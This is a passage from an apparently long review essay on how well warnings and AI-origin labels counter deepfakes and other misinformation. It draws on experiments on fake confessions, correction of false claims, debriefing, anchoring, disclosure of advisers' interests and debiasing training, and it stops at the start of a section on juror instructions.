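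If visible flaws help people accept a warning, the same warning should work less well on a better forgery. The second experiment allows a rough check, because some participants saw the genuine recording with a false warning that it was a deepfake, which to a viewer is much like seeing a flawless deepfake with a correct warning. These participants gave an average guilt rating of 1.29, compared with 2.18 for the genuine recording without a warning, which makes R about 64%. The difference between 64% and 37% could be due to chance, since the analysis found no significant difference in how well the warnings worked on the two videos. Still, the deepfake dates from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones have fewer flaws to notice.

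### Why did a generic warning work?

Some participants in the second experiment saw a generic warning, which asked them to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The warning lowered the average guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73, so R was 42%, close to the figure for the specific warning. But it didn't make people more likely to think that the video was fake. The average answer to the question of whether it was fake was 0.18 with the generic warning and 0.27 without a warning, both close to "impossible to say".

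This is odd, because a warning about deepfakes should affect judgements of guilt by making people suspect a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky think the generic warning may have made people less certain about video in general without convincing them that this particular video was fake. The warning also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine recording, from 2.18 to 1.49, so they advise against generic warnings.

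The unwarned group's answers suggest another explanation. These participants were fairly confident that Carter was guilty, but when asked about deepfakes, they couldn't say whether the video was real. Perhaps they hadn't thought about deepfakes until then. The researchers' description of the procedure suggests that participants had already rated Carter's guilt by that point. If so, their doubts came too late to affect the rating. The generic warning may have raised the same doubts before participants rated his guilt. Researchers could test this by asking some participants about deepfakes before asking about guilt.

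The two warnings may still differ in how well they work. With groups of only 40 and 34 people, the specific warning could be anywhere from 0.5 standard deviations better than the other to 0.4 worse.

### A fake witness

Spearing and colleagues, who include both Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults in five groups of about 250. All participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run crash that had seriously injured a woman. In the briefing, a local politician named Christian Whittaker commented on the dangerous road. The baseline group read nothing else. The other groups then watched a deepfake, a little under a minute long, of a woman telling a podcast that she had seen Whittaker driving the car. Half of these viewers first saw a specific warning, which stayed on the screen for at least five seconds.

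In the first experiment, the warning lowered guilt scores by about 0.76 standard deviations, a large effect for two sentences of text. But people who saw the warning still thought Whittaker was significantly more likely to be guilty than people who had never seen the video did.

Spearing and colleagues tested whether the warning would work better if viewers also had a reason to distrust the witness. In the first experiment, they gave her a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that people often consider foreign-accented speakers less credible. Viewers instead found the Indian-accented witness more reliable and were more inclined to believe her accusation. The warning worked about equally well for both accents. The researchers suggest that British viewers may notice artificial speech more easily in a familiar accent.

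In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her reduced the video's influence but didn't make the warning more effective. The warning lowered guilt scores by about 0.73 standard deviations when she was introduced as a doctor and by only 0.27 when she was introduced as a fraudster.

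There was less influence to remove in the fraudster's case, so it helps to compare the warnings by R, which can be roughly estimated from the published test statistics. For a comparison between two groups, the square root of the F statistic is the difference between them in standard errors. If the baseline is 0, the four groups that saw the video are at about 24.8 (doctor, no warning), 16.6 (doctor, warning), 14.7 (fraudster, no warning) and 11.6 (fraudster, warning). R is then about 67% with the doctor (16.6 / 24.8) and about 79% with the fraudster (11.6 / 14.7). This is consistent with the researchers' statement that the warning and the discrediting voiceover together cut the effect by about half, since 11.6 / 24.8 is 47%. A similar calculation for the first experiment gives an R of about 60%.

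| Video | Warning | R |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe confession, deepfake | Specific | 37% |
| Bribe confession, deepfake | Generic | 42% |
| Bribe confession, genuine recording | Specific, but false | 64% |
| Hit-and-run accusation, first experiment | Specific | about 60% |
| Hit-and-run accusation by a "doctor" | Specific | about 67% |
| Hit-and-run accusation by a "fraudster" | Specific | about 79% |

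The larger experiments suggest that 37% is probably too low as a general estimate of how much influence remains after a specific warning. But the two sets of experiments differ in ways that could affect the result. The hit-and-run warning was less definite, and the briefing described a crime that someone must have committed but named no other suspect. Spearing and colleagues think people were reluctant to reject the accusation because that left them without a culprit.

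The witness's reputation also continued to matter to people who had seen the warning. The estimated gap between the doctor and the fraudster was 5.0 standard errors with the warning and 10.1 without it. If the video is fake, the woman never made the accusation, so her reputation should not matter. Warned viewers seem to have still treated her words partly as real testimony, though some may just have thought the video could be genuine.

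### Deepfakes of real politicians

Both earlier sets of experiments used invented people, about whom participants knew almost nothing. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested deepfakes of real politicians on more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova (2026) describes these experiments in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In the American video, Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic member of Congress, appeared to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appeared to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Other participants watched a genuine political address.

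Viewers found the fake speeches much less believable than the genuine ones, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, presumably because other people's opinions of them were already low. The videos didn't change people's views on the issues. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi speech, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

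Straight after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted its claims point by point. It made them even less likely to believe that the footage was real, but it did not restore the politician's reputation. Other participants read general advice on spotting false news beforehand, which had almost no effect. In the experiments with Carter and Whittaker, by contrast, specific warnings reduced both belief in the video and its influence. Timing may explain the difference, since a fact-check has to undo an impression that viewers have already formed. The outcome measured may also explain it, because people can dislike a politician more without believing any new fact about her.

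*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested 2,085 people's responses to fake videos suggesting scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice, and concluded that journalistic fact-checks can reduce the harm to reputations. Accusations like these make specific claims that a fact-check can refute, whereas the damage from a video of Pelosi appearing to praise rioters may come mostly from watching her do it.

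Hameleers and his colleagues questioned their participants again two and five days later. By the last round, most of the damage to both politicians had faded. Clark and Lewandowsky, like Spearing and colleagues, measured judgments of guilt only once, straight after the video, so the residual influence they found might also fade. But real deepfakes often circulate for days, and people may see them several times. In the American experiment, a second viewing damaged Pelosi's reputation further, although it didn't make the speech more believable.

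### Could something else explain the results?

The most serious objection to the experiments with Carter and Palmer is their fictional setting. Participants judged an invented person from a video that was fake even within the story. Since Carter doesn't exist, there is no fact about whether he took a bribe, and some participants may have assumed the video was meant to show what happened in the story.

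Clark and Lewandowsky reply that people readily judge fictional characters. Few filmgoers would call a murderer in a film innocent just because the film is fiction. They also point out that participants' written explanations discussed the evidence within the story, and that none showed confusion about what was real. But they acknowledge that some of the influence may have arisen because participants didn't pay attention to how the task was set up.

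The comparison with films arguably supports the objection. Filmgoers accept what a film shows because, within the story, it happened. Participants who treated Carter's video the same way would take his confession as part of the plot, even if they knew that the researchers had made the video with AI. The hit-and-run experiments reduce this problem because a written briefing set out the facts of the case and the video was clearly a separate piece of evidence. The study of politicians avoids the problem by using real people, but it measured liking rather than belief in a factual accusation.

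Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. For example, they might have suspected that the warning was a trick and the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of such guessing in the written explanations, and point out that even people who believed the warning relied on the video. This addresses the suspected trick, but people who have just watched a video about Carter may still feel obliged to use it when they rate his guilt. Spearing and colleagues made their purpose less obvious by adding five unrelated questions, such as whether the police had been effective. In their first experiment, they also asked people to describe the crash in their own words before rating anyone's guilt.

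The exclusion rules in the Carter experiments could also have raised the estimate of residual influence. To stay in the analysis, people who had seen the confession had to remember where Carter said the money was hidden, a detail from the last few seconds of the video. Those who took the warning seriously and stopped listening would have been excluded. The researchers excluded 29 people for failing attention checks in the first experiment and 49 in the second. These exclusions can't be the whole explanation, because Spearing and colleagues excluded nobody from their first experiment and still found a large residual influence.

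Viewers may also have suspected Carter for reasons that didn't depend on believing his confession. The suspicious setting, a secret recording in a bar, doesn't seem to explain their ratings by itself, because the baseline group saw the same scene and its average rating was slightly below the midpoint. But only those who saw the deepfake learned that Carter had been accused of taking a bribe. Some may have thought that nobody would bother to forge a confession from an honest man. This reasoning is weak, since honest officials also have enemies, but it doesn't rely on the confession being real. The written explanations suggest that most people did rely on the confession, though people can't always say what influenced them. A typical explanation was that Carter "admitted that he took the money".

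### What would a better test look like?

A better test would include a group of people who read that someone had forged a video of Carter confessing to a bribe but never watched it. If they considered him as guilty as people who saw the video with a warning did, the video's remaining influence would come from the accusation itself. If they considered him less guilty, it would come from seeing and hearing him confess.

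Another group should read the confession as text, with the same warning. Without this group, researchers can't tell whether a video confession influences people more than a written one after a warning. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* and found that many did not compare deepfakes with any other kind of misinformation. They considered the evidence inconclusive on whether deepfakes are unusually persuasive.

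Researchers could separate doubt that the video is fake from a failure to disregard it by showing some participants how they made the deepfake, with the original footage next to the finished version, to remove the doubt. They could also ask everyone to estimate the probability that the video was real and the probability that the person was guilty, instead of using a scale on which "impossible to say" lies between yes and no. They could then calculate how much influence each person's doubts could justify, and count only the excess as a failure.

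Researchers should either use a scenario that participants believe is real and explain it fully afterwards, or check how participants understood the fiction, as Clark and Lewandowsky recommend. They also suggest varying the source of the warning, for example between the platform, an independent fact-checker and the police. Participants should answer again after a week or more, and some should see the video several times in between.

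Showing that a warning neutralizes a deepfake would also take many more participants. To show with an equivalence test that R lies within 10% of zero, given an original effect of 2.43 points like Carter's, the warned and baseline groups would have to differ by less than 0.24 points. Ratings on this scale typically have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so even if the warning worked perfectly, the test would need roughly 750 people per group to have an 80% chance of success. Spearing and colleagues had about 250 per group, which was ample for detecting the influence that remained.

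## Why does information keep its influence after people learn to discount it?

Accepting that a piece of information is worthless is not enough to correct a judgement it has already affected. For decades before platforms began to label AI content, psychologists used invented news reports, false test scores and arbitrary numbers to study what else is needed. Their results help to explain why about half of the people who believed that Carter's confession was a deepfake still held it against him. In some of the studies, people did manage to discard what they had learned.

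### What does correcting a judgement require?

People know what impression they have formed, but often not how they formed it. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) illustrates this with an invented case. Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm, interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and not especially bright, and argues against hiring him. She then wonders whether his race affected her impression, which is hard to determine by introspection.

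Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out the theory of *mental contamination* in 1994. They defined it as an unwanted judgement, emotion or behaviour that results from mental processing a person is unaware of or cannot control. "Unwanted" means that the person would prefer not to be influenced in that way, whatever an outside observer thinks. Rocchè, in *Exclusionary reasons and mental contamination*, summarises the four conditions a person has to meet to avoid it:

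1. She is aware that an unwanted process is affecting her.
2. She wants to correct for it.
3. She knows the direction and size of the bias.
4. She has enough control over her thinking to adjust her judgement.

Failing any one of them leaves the judgement contaminated. Ms. Green suspects a bias and presumably wants to be fair, but she cannot tell how much higher she would have rated a white candidate who gave the same answers.

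An AI-origin label helps with only part of this:

| Condition | What the label supplies | What the viewer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The fact that AI made the content | To notice that the content is affecting them |
| Motivation | Nothing directly | A reason to resist the influence |
| Direction and size | Nothing | To work out which way the content moved them, and how far |
| Ability to adjust | Nothing | To change the judgement itself |

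A veracity warning gives viewers more information. If a confession is fake, a viewer who relied on it has probably overestimated the person's guilt, so the direction of the bias is clear, but its size is not.

Readers in the experiments with AI-written policy messages may have lacked the motivation to resist persuasion, because the label gave them no obvious reason to. The warning about a chatbot's political bias did give them a reason, and it reduced persuasion.

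People also seem to find it easier to drop information because it is wrong than because they are not supposed to use it, as many jurors must. Rocchè describes an experiment by Golding and Hauselt (1994) in which people rated how nice a teaching assistant was after hearing something bad about the assistant. Some then heard the speaker take it back with words like "I probably shouldn't have told you those things", but their ratings were about as low as those of people who heard no such request. Others heard that the speaker had confused the assistant with someone else, and they gave higher ratings. An AI-origin label does not indicate that the content is wrong or that readers should not use it.

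Even being aware of the influence may not stop it. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* reports an experiment in which people chose between colours with help from sources of stated reliability. Some sources were 50% reliable, no better than tossing a coin. People still leaned towards the colour those sources supported, and when asked, they correctly reported being influenced more when there were more of these sources. The bias did not significantly reduce their accuracy, so they may not have thought it worth the effort to resist.

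### Correcting too little or too much

Wilson and Brekke's model implies that people who try to correct a judgement will often correct too much or too little. Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed this idea in their flexible correction model, which Petty, Wegener and White (1998) applied to persuasion in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*. In this model, people look for a possible source of bias, form a theory about its direction and size, and adjust their judgement to match the theory, which may not match the actual bias.

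Take the town official from the earlier example, whose forged confession raised ratings of his guilt from 10 to 50, a bias of 40 points. A viewer who learns that the confession is fake subtracts whatever she thinks the video added:

| Bias she thinks she has | Corrected rating | R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | No correction |
| 15 | 35 | 63% | Under-correction |
| 40 | 10 | 0% | Accurate correction |
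| 48 | 2 | −20% | Over-correction |

A warning can also bias a viewer whom the video never affected. If she would have answered 10 anyway but subtracts 8 points to be safe, she ends up at 2. Even an R of 0% can result from errors that cancel out. If half the viewers end at 0 and the other half at 20, the average is 10, although nobody has made an accurate correction.

Petty and colleagues found something like over-correction among 120 students at Ohio State University. The students first read an interview in which the speaker either praised Ohio State students or compared them unfavourably with those at the University of Michigan, a rival. They then read the speaker's argument for compulsory exams for final-year students. Students given no further instructions were more favourable to the exams when they liked the speaker (0.18 in standardised units) than when they didn't (−0.35). Among students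 reminded not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them, the difference ran slightly the other way, with averages of −0.07 for the likable speaker and 0.23 for the dislikable one.

In a second experiment, some students had good reason to think carefully about the speech, because the university might introduce the exams the following year. The speaker's likability made almost no difference to them, but when the researchers told them to set it aside, the dislikable speaker became more persuasive than the likable one. This suggests that people can correct for a bias they don't have, though the experiment was small, with 56 students in eight groups.

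A chance event during that experiment showed that an instruction to correct can fail when people don't want to follow it. Midway through, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, and Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately. Before the match, students who received the instruction rated their effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker at 8.2 out of 11. After it, students rated their effort at 5.1 with the instruction and 4.8 without, and the instruction had no effect on their attitudes. Viewers might respond similarly to a label on a video attacking a politician they hate.

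People sometimes overcorrect even when they aren't told which bias to correct for. Khan, Dang and Mack (2014), in *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments*, asked 130 women to read a conversation in which a man comments on a woman's grades. When his remark was ambiguous, women with traditional views about gender judged him more favourably than women with egalitarian views. A general instruction to adjust for any bias reversed that pattern. When he was plainly rude, everyone judged him unfavourably, with or without the instruction.

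*The smell of bias*, by Stapel, Martin and Schwarz (1998), suggests a limit to vague warnings. Across three studies with 333 students, those told to correct their judgments only if they felt something might be influencing them did so when the source of influence was obvious, but not when it was subtle. Stapel later admitted to fabricating data in other papers. Khan and colleagues point out that this paper has not been retracted, but its result needs independent support.

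In a passage that Econlib quotes, Wilson and Brekke review experiments on forewarning and report that awareness sometimes eliminated a bias, sometimes led people to adjust too little or too much, and sometimes led to no adjustment. One example was priming, in which thinking about kindness makes people rate a stranger as kinder. People who realised why kindness was on their minds rated the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would have. Part of that evidence now looks weaker, because McCarthy and colleagues (2018) found an effect close to zero when more than twenty laboratories repeated a classic experiment on priming with hostility. An effect that small makes it hard to study how people correct for it.

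### The warehouse fire

A correction can fail even when its meaning is clear. Psychologists usually demonstrate this with a story about a warehouse fire, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert used in a well-known 1994 study. Participants read 10 to 15 short messages about the fire. An early one implies that somebody carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later one says that the closet was empty. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The questions don't mention the closet, but many people still bring up the flammable materials.

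The tendency of a claim to keep influencing people after it has been corrected is called the *continued influence effect*. The standard experiment includes a comparison group that never saw the claim. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that a correction usually reduces people's reliance on the claim, but often not to the level of that group. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that the effect occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, and in people whom researchers have warned in advance that misinformation tends to persist.

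One explanation is that readers build a mental model of the story, in which badly stored materials caught fire and exploded. A correction that removes the materials leaves the explosion without a cause, and readers may prefer a complete story with a false part to one with a gap. If so, a correction should work better when it offers another cause. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the claim about materials in the closet when the report also gave evidence of arson.

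Another explanation is that a correction does not delete the original claim from memory. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes the knowledge revision theory, in which anything related to a claim can bring it to mind, whether or not the claim is correct. The claim and its correction then compete. A question about explosions easily brings flammable materials to mind, while the correction that the closet was empty takes more effort to recall. If this theory is right, repeating the false claim or delaying the correction should increase the claim's influence.

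*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) supports both explanations. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, and worse when they came late or people had encountered the claim several times.

Neither explanation accounts well for the influence of the Carter deepfake, though. The video was the only sign that anyone had taken a bribe, so rejecting it left no crime to explain. The gap explanation fits the unsolved hit-and-run better. Participants also rated Carter's guilt within minutes of reading the warning, which gave them little time to forget it.

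Rocchè discusses another possibility, Spinoza's view that understanding a claim already involves believing it and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. People who have accepted a claim also start to build explanations around it, and these can survive after they reject the claim. This could apply to a video even when the warning comes first, because viewers have to understand the confession before they can reject it.

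### How much influence do corrections leave?

Published averages for the influence that remains range from almost nothing to nearly half of the original effect. They mostly concern statements that people have learned are false, so they are better evidence about veracity warnings than about AI-origin labels.

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 people in total. Misinformation had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, and 0.75 to 1.06 remained after a correction. R, the ratio of the remaining effect to the original one, is 31% using the lower figures and 34% using the higher ones, close to the 37% in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment. The comparison is rough because not every experiment contributed to every average.

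Walter and Tukachinsky found that misinformation had a far smaller remaining effect after correction in 32 studies with 6,527 people. The average correlation was −0.05, equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, and was barely statistically significant. By this estimate, corrections removed almost all of the misinformation's effect.

Corrections of false claims about science have caused the most argument. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín concluded from a meta-analysis that such corrections were, on average, unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 in the corrected version of the paper. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this figure combines how much corrections reduced false beliefs, counted as positive, with how much false belief remained, counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares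 this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight.

Simmons separated the two kinds of result and found that corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations and left an effect of 0.39. If both figures came from the same experiments, R would be 0.39 / (0.48 + 0.39), or about 45%. But in a reply to their critics, Chan and Albarracin (2025) report that only 28% of the experiments measured both. Chan and Albarracin also say that they never claimed corrections had no effect, and that they used "debunking" to mean eliminating a false belief, not just weakening it. Their disagreement with Butler and colleagues is partly about whether a correction has to neutralize a claim to count as a success.

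Chan and Albarracin also found signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study corrections may be leaving failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence may be leaving out results where little influence persists. If so, each average is probably too large, and it is hard to tell whether R is too high or too low. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the experiments are too different from each other.

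The differences between corrections are more useful than the overall average. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found an average correlation of 0.35 between corrections and lower belief in misinformation, with large variations:

| Type of misinformation or correction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Misinformation invented for an experiment | 0.48 |
| Real-world misinformation | 0.14 |
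| Health | 0.27 |
| Politics | 0.15 |
| Rebuttal | 0.38 |
| Forewarning | 0.16 |
| Appeal to coherence | 0.55 |

A brief label shown with a post is more like a forewarning than a rebuttal, and the content that worries legislators is real and often political. Carter and Whittaker were fictional, so these figures suggest that the deepfake warnings would be less effective in practice than they appeared.

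A correction can also remove the same amount of influence from two claims but neutralize only the weaker one. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* describes an experiment in which corrections were about equally effective against positive and negative messages. The negative messages initially had a stronger effect, so they still had some influence after correction, while the positive messages had no significant influence left. Accusations and scandals may be hard to neutralize for this reason alone.

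### Does the influence come back?

Viewers may remember a video after they have forgotten its label. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, describe this as a possible cause of the *sleeper effect*, in which a message that people initially discounted becomes more influential over time. In this explanation, people remember the core of the message but forget the warning, the correction or the source's poor reputation.

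The effect has two versions. In the absolute version, the discredited message becomes more persuasive than it was at first. In the relative version, its influence fades, but more slowly than that of the same message from a trusted source. The relative version can affect R just as much. Suppose a video shifts opinion by 40 points without a label and by 20 with one, so R is 50%. If both groups are 20 points above the baseline a month later, R has risen to 100%, although the labeled group is no more convinced than before.

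Carl Hovland and his colleagues reported the sleeper effect, in which a discounted message becomes more persuasive over time, in the 1940s after studying American soldiers who had watched an army film. Other researchers had such trouble reproducing it that Gillig and Greenwald asked in 1974 whether it was time to abandon the idea. Pratkanis and colleagues (1988) then obtained it reliably, but only when people paid attention to the arguments and learned afterwards that the message was unreliable. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion increased over time when both the message and the discrediting information had a strong initial impact, and that the increase was larger when the discrediting information came after the message.

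The absolute effect is therefore real, but it occurs only under certain conditions, and most AI labels don't meet them. They appear before or alongside the content, and an AI-origin label that barely reduces an argument's influence has little effect to lose. The absolute effect is more likely when people read a fact-check after watching a convincing deepfake. Even then, the damage deepfakes did to real politicians mostly faded instead of growing.

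A more ordinary reason is that corrections fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple reminders about accuracy made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. Repetition can also work against a correction, because people tend to rate statements as truer after seeing them again. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) reviewed 182 studies of this tendency, with 31,184 participants, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. A platform that keeps recommending a labelled video may therefore be reducing the label's effect.

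### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

Researchers who deceive participants normally tell them the truth at the end, in a debriefing. A debriefing is about as authoritative as a correction can be, because it comes from the people who invented the falsehood.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether debriefing removes the influence of false feedback, with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Students tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then explained that these results had been assigned in advance and at random. Students who had been told they did well still thought they were better at the task than those who had been told they did badly. In the second experiment, other students watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing,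 and their opinions of the performers also persisted.

People had apparently found reasons for their scores. Rocchè quotes an account of one student who decided she was good at judging suicide notes because she enjoyed the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who had killed herself. She still had that reason to believe in her ability after the false score was withdrawn.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) examined the role of such explanations by having participants read two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Some participants then wrote an explanation of the connection. Participants' beliefs persisted after they learned that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggested that producing explanations contributed to this. Across experiments, Chan, Jones and colleagues also found that corrections were less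 effective when people had come up with reasons to support the misinformation. This could be one reason why warnings did not help people who wrote essays with a biased autocomplete tool.

Debriefing can be improved. Ross and his co-workers also tried a "process" debriefing, which explained how beliefs persist after the evidence for them is gone, and it generally removed the students' false beliefs about their own ability. In 2007, McFarland, Cheam and Buehler reproduced the original effect, but largely eliminated it by telling people that the test was bogus as well as the score. Perhaps some of the original students had reasonably concluded that the task measured a real skill and that they still had some idea of how they had done.

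### Debriefing people about political misinformation

Standard debriefings do not work reliably on political topics. In a study of 1,827 Americans, *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier experiments on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and elections. Some participants answered the main questions before the debriefing, others after it, and a third group saw only harmless content.

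The false claims about vaccines increased vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with the harmless content. Among people who had read the debriefing first, the increase was 8.4 points, so R was 59%. The debriefed group was clearly still more hesitant than the baseline group, but how much the debriefing helped is much less certain. The 5.9-point difference between the two misinformation groups has a standard error of 3.6, so the debriefing might have had no effect or removed most of the influence. In the election experiment, the false claims had no measurable effect on the sample as a whole, so there was little for a debriefing to correct.

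Clayton and colleagues had more success with non-political myths, such as that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. They then designed a stronger debriefing for political claims. Participants read a detailed fact-check right after answering the questions and had to click a button to confirm that they had seen false information. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, the new debriefing improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

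The improvement is impressive, but people who have just affirmed that a claim is false may feel bound to answer the next question consistently. Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the change is sincere and lasting. The stronger debriefing also combined several elements, so the experiments do not show whether the fact-check, the timing or the button produced the improvement. This matters in practice because a platform could copy the button more easily than the fact-check.

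Other studies have followed up with people later. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, interviewed 373 people about a week after they had watched a video. Some of those who had received misinformation about the video still endorsed that misinformation despite a debriefing. Greene and Murphy got more encouraging results from 1,547 people who read invented news stories about COVID-19 and then a detailed debriefing. One story had originally made people about 5% less willing to download a contact-tracing app. A week later, such small effects on health plans had disappeared, and belief in the stories and false memories of them had declined.

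Greene and Murphy did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so they debriefed every participant. Without an undebriefed group for comparison, some of the decline might be due to forgetting. Fewer than half of the original 4,228 participants returned, and those who did may have taken the debriefing more seriously than the rest. But participants also became less likely to believe new false stories, which forgetting wouldn't explain.

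A careful debriefing can help correct even people's false memories of their own past. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers debriefed participants whom they had led to remember events that never happened. Three days later, very few of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey still reported a false memory or belief.

### Anchors, advisers and retouched photographs

A debriefing comes afterwards, while an AI label usually gives people the chance to be on their guard, but that doesn't always help either. An arbitrary number can pull an estimate towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Rocchè describes a study in which judges tended to fine a noisy nightclub more when it was called Club 11866 than when it was called Club 58.

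Wilson, Houston and colleagues tested a warning against this influence in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996). Students worked with an arbitrary number, for instance by copying out pages of numbers, and then estimated something unrelated, such as how many students would develop cancer. The researchers told some of them that a number in people's heads can affect their answers and asked them not to let this happen. The warned students' estimates still moved towards the number. They knew about the bias but could not observe how far it had shifted their estimates.

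The finding is less secure than it once seemed. Brewer and Chapman (2002) found that anchoring by numbers people merely notice is fragile and depends on small details of the procedure. Anchoring is much stronger when people first consider whether the true answer is higher or lower than the number. Klein and colleagues (2014) reproduced that version across dozens of samples in a large replication project. The first kind of anchoring is a small, unstable bias, so people's failure to correct for it is weak evidence about warnings in general.

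Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment in which students guessed the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and received advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In half of the pairs where the adviser benefited from a high guess, this conflict of interest was disclosed.

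Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The people they advised guessed about $14, $17 and $18 on average, respectively. Disclosure led people to discount the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but it also led advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4, which more than offset the extra discount. Advisers may have felt that exaggerating was more acceptable once the other person knew about their interest.

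Later research has not always found this harm. One example is Ismayilov and Potters's 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. The original result also does not carry over directly to AI labels, because they disclose who made the content, not what the maker stands to gain. The result is still relevant because experiments on labels normally hold the content fixed, while outside the laboratory someone who has to label a video can respond by making it more extreme.

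When the advice itself doesn't change, knowing that an adviser has a vested interest can help people discount the advice a good deal. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports an experiment in which people overvalued options whose advantages speakers kept repeating. The bias averaged 28.3 points without a warning. It averaged about 8.8 points among people who had read that the speakers had vested interests, a figure calculated from the published averages for everyone and for the unwarned group. If unbiased people would score zero, R, the share of the bias that remained, is 31%. A warning like this gives people a motive to correct for the bias and shows them its direction.

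Labels on retouched photographs are the closest precedent for AI-origin labels. Since 2017, France has required advertisers to label commercial photographs that alter a model's figure, in the hope that women will compare themselves less with impossible bodies. In an early experiment by Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues (2012), women who saw fashion images with warning labels were less dissatisfied with their bodies than women who saw them without. Most later experiments found no benefit. In one by Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues (2013), a detailed label even increased dissatisfaction among women who often compared their looks with other people's. Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers reviewed the research in 2020 and found little evidence that the labels help.

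A detailed label can direct attention to the part of the body that the retoucher changed. More fundamentally, a woman can know that a photograph is retouched and still feel worse after looking at it, because her dissatisfaction is not a conclusion about the model that she can withdraw when the evidence turns out to be false. The same may be true of the reassurance people get from a flattering chatbot, or the dislike they feel for a politician after a fake speech.

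### Can training do better than a warning?

Unlike a warning, training gives people practice at finding and correcting their own errors. The usual objection is that they improve only while they know they are being tested. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) therefore tested 290 business students without telling them that the training and the test were connected.

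The training was a detective game that took 80 to 100 minutes. Players made decisions that often reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. After each level they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on more problems. In a separate class, the students decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure, a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold only if they compared two graphs.

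After one session of the training game, 58.8% of students chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not yet played, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. The students had no reason to connect the session with the case, and the effect did not fade significantly among those who had trained six or seven weeks earlier.

Sellier and colleagues did not assign students to sessions at random, and the trained group scored somewhat higher on a test of reflective thinking. The difference between the groups' choices remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores. It was also at least as large among students who trained within three days before or after the case, who were probably more alike. But most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

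The game probably differs from a warning because it gave players feedback. They found out how large their errors were and got another chance to correct them. A person who scrolls past a labelled video never learns how far it has shifted their opinion, so they can't learn to correct for it. In some settings it is easier to avoid the problem by not looking at the content, as a reviewer might do with an AI output that a monitor has flagged.

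## Do jurors follow an instruction to disregard evidence?

Jurors often give some weight to evidence that a judge has told them to disregard. They are better at disregarding it when they have a reason to think it is wrong. These instructions are much older than AI labels, and they are stricter, because a judge tells jurors not to use the evidence, while a label only tells viewers what they are looking at.

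### Why do courts rely on these instructions?

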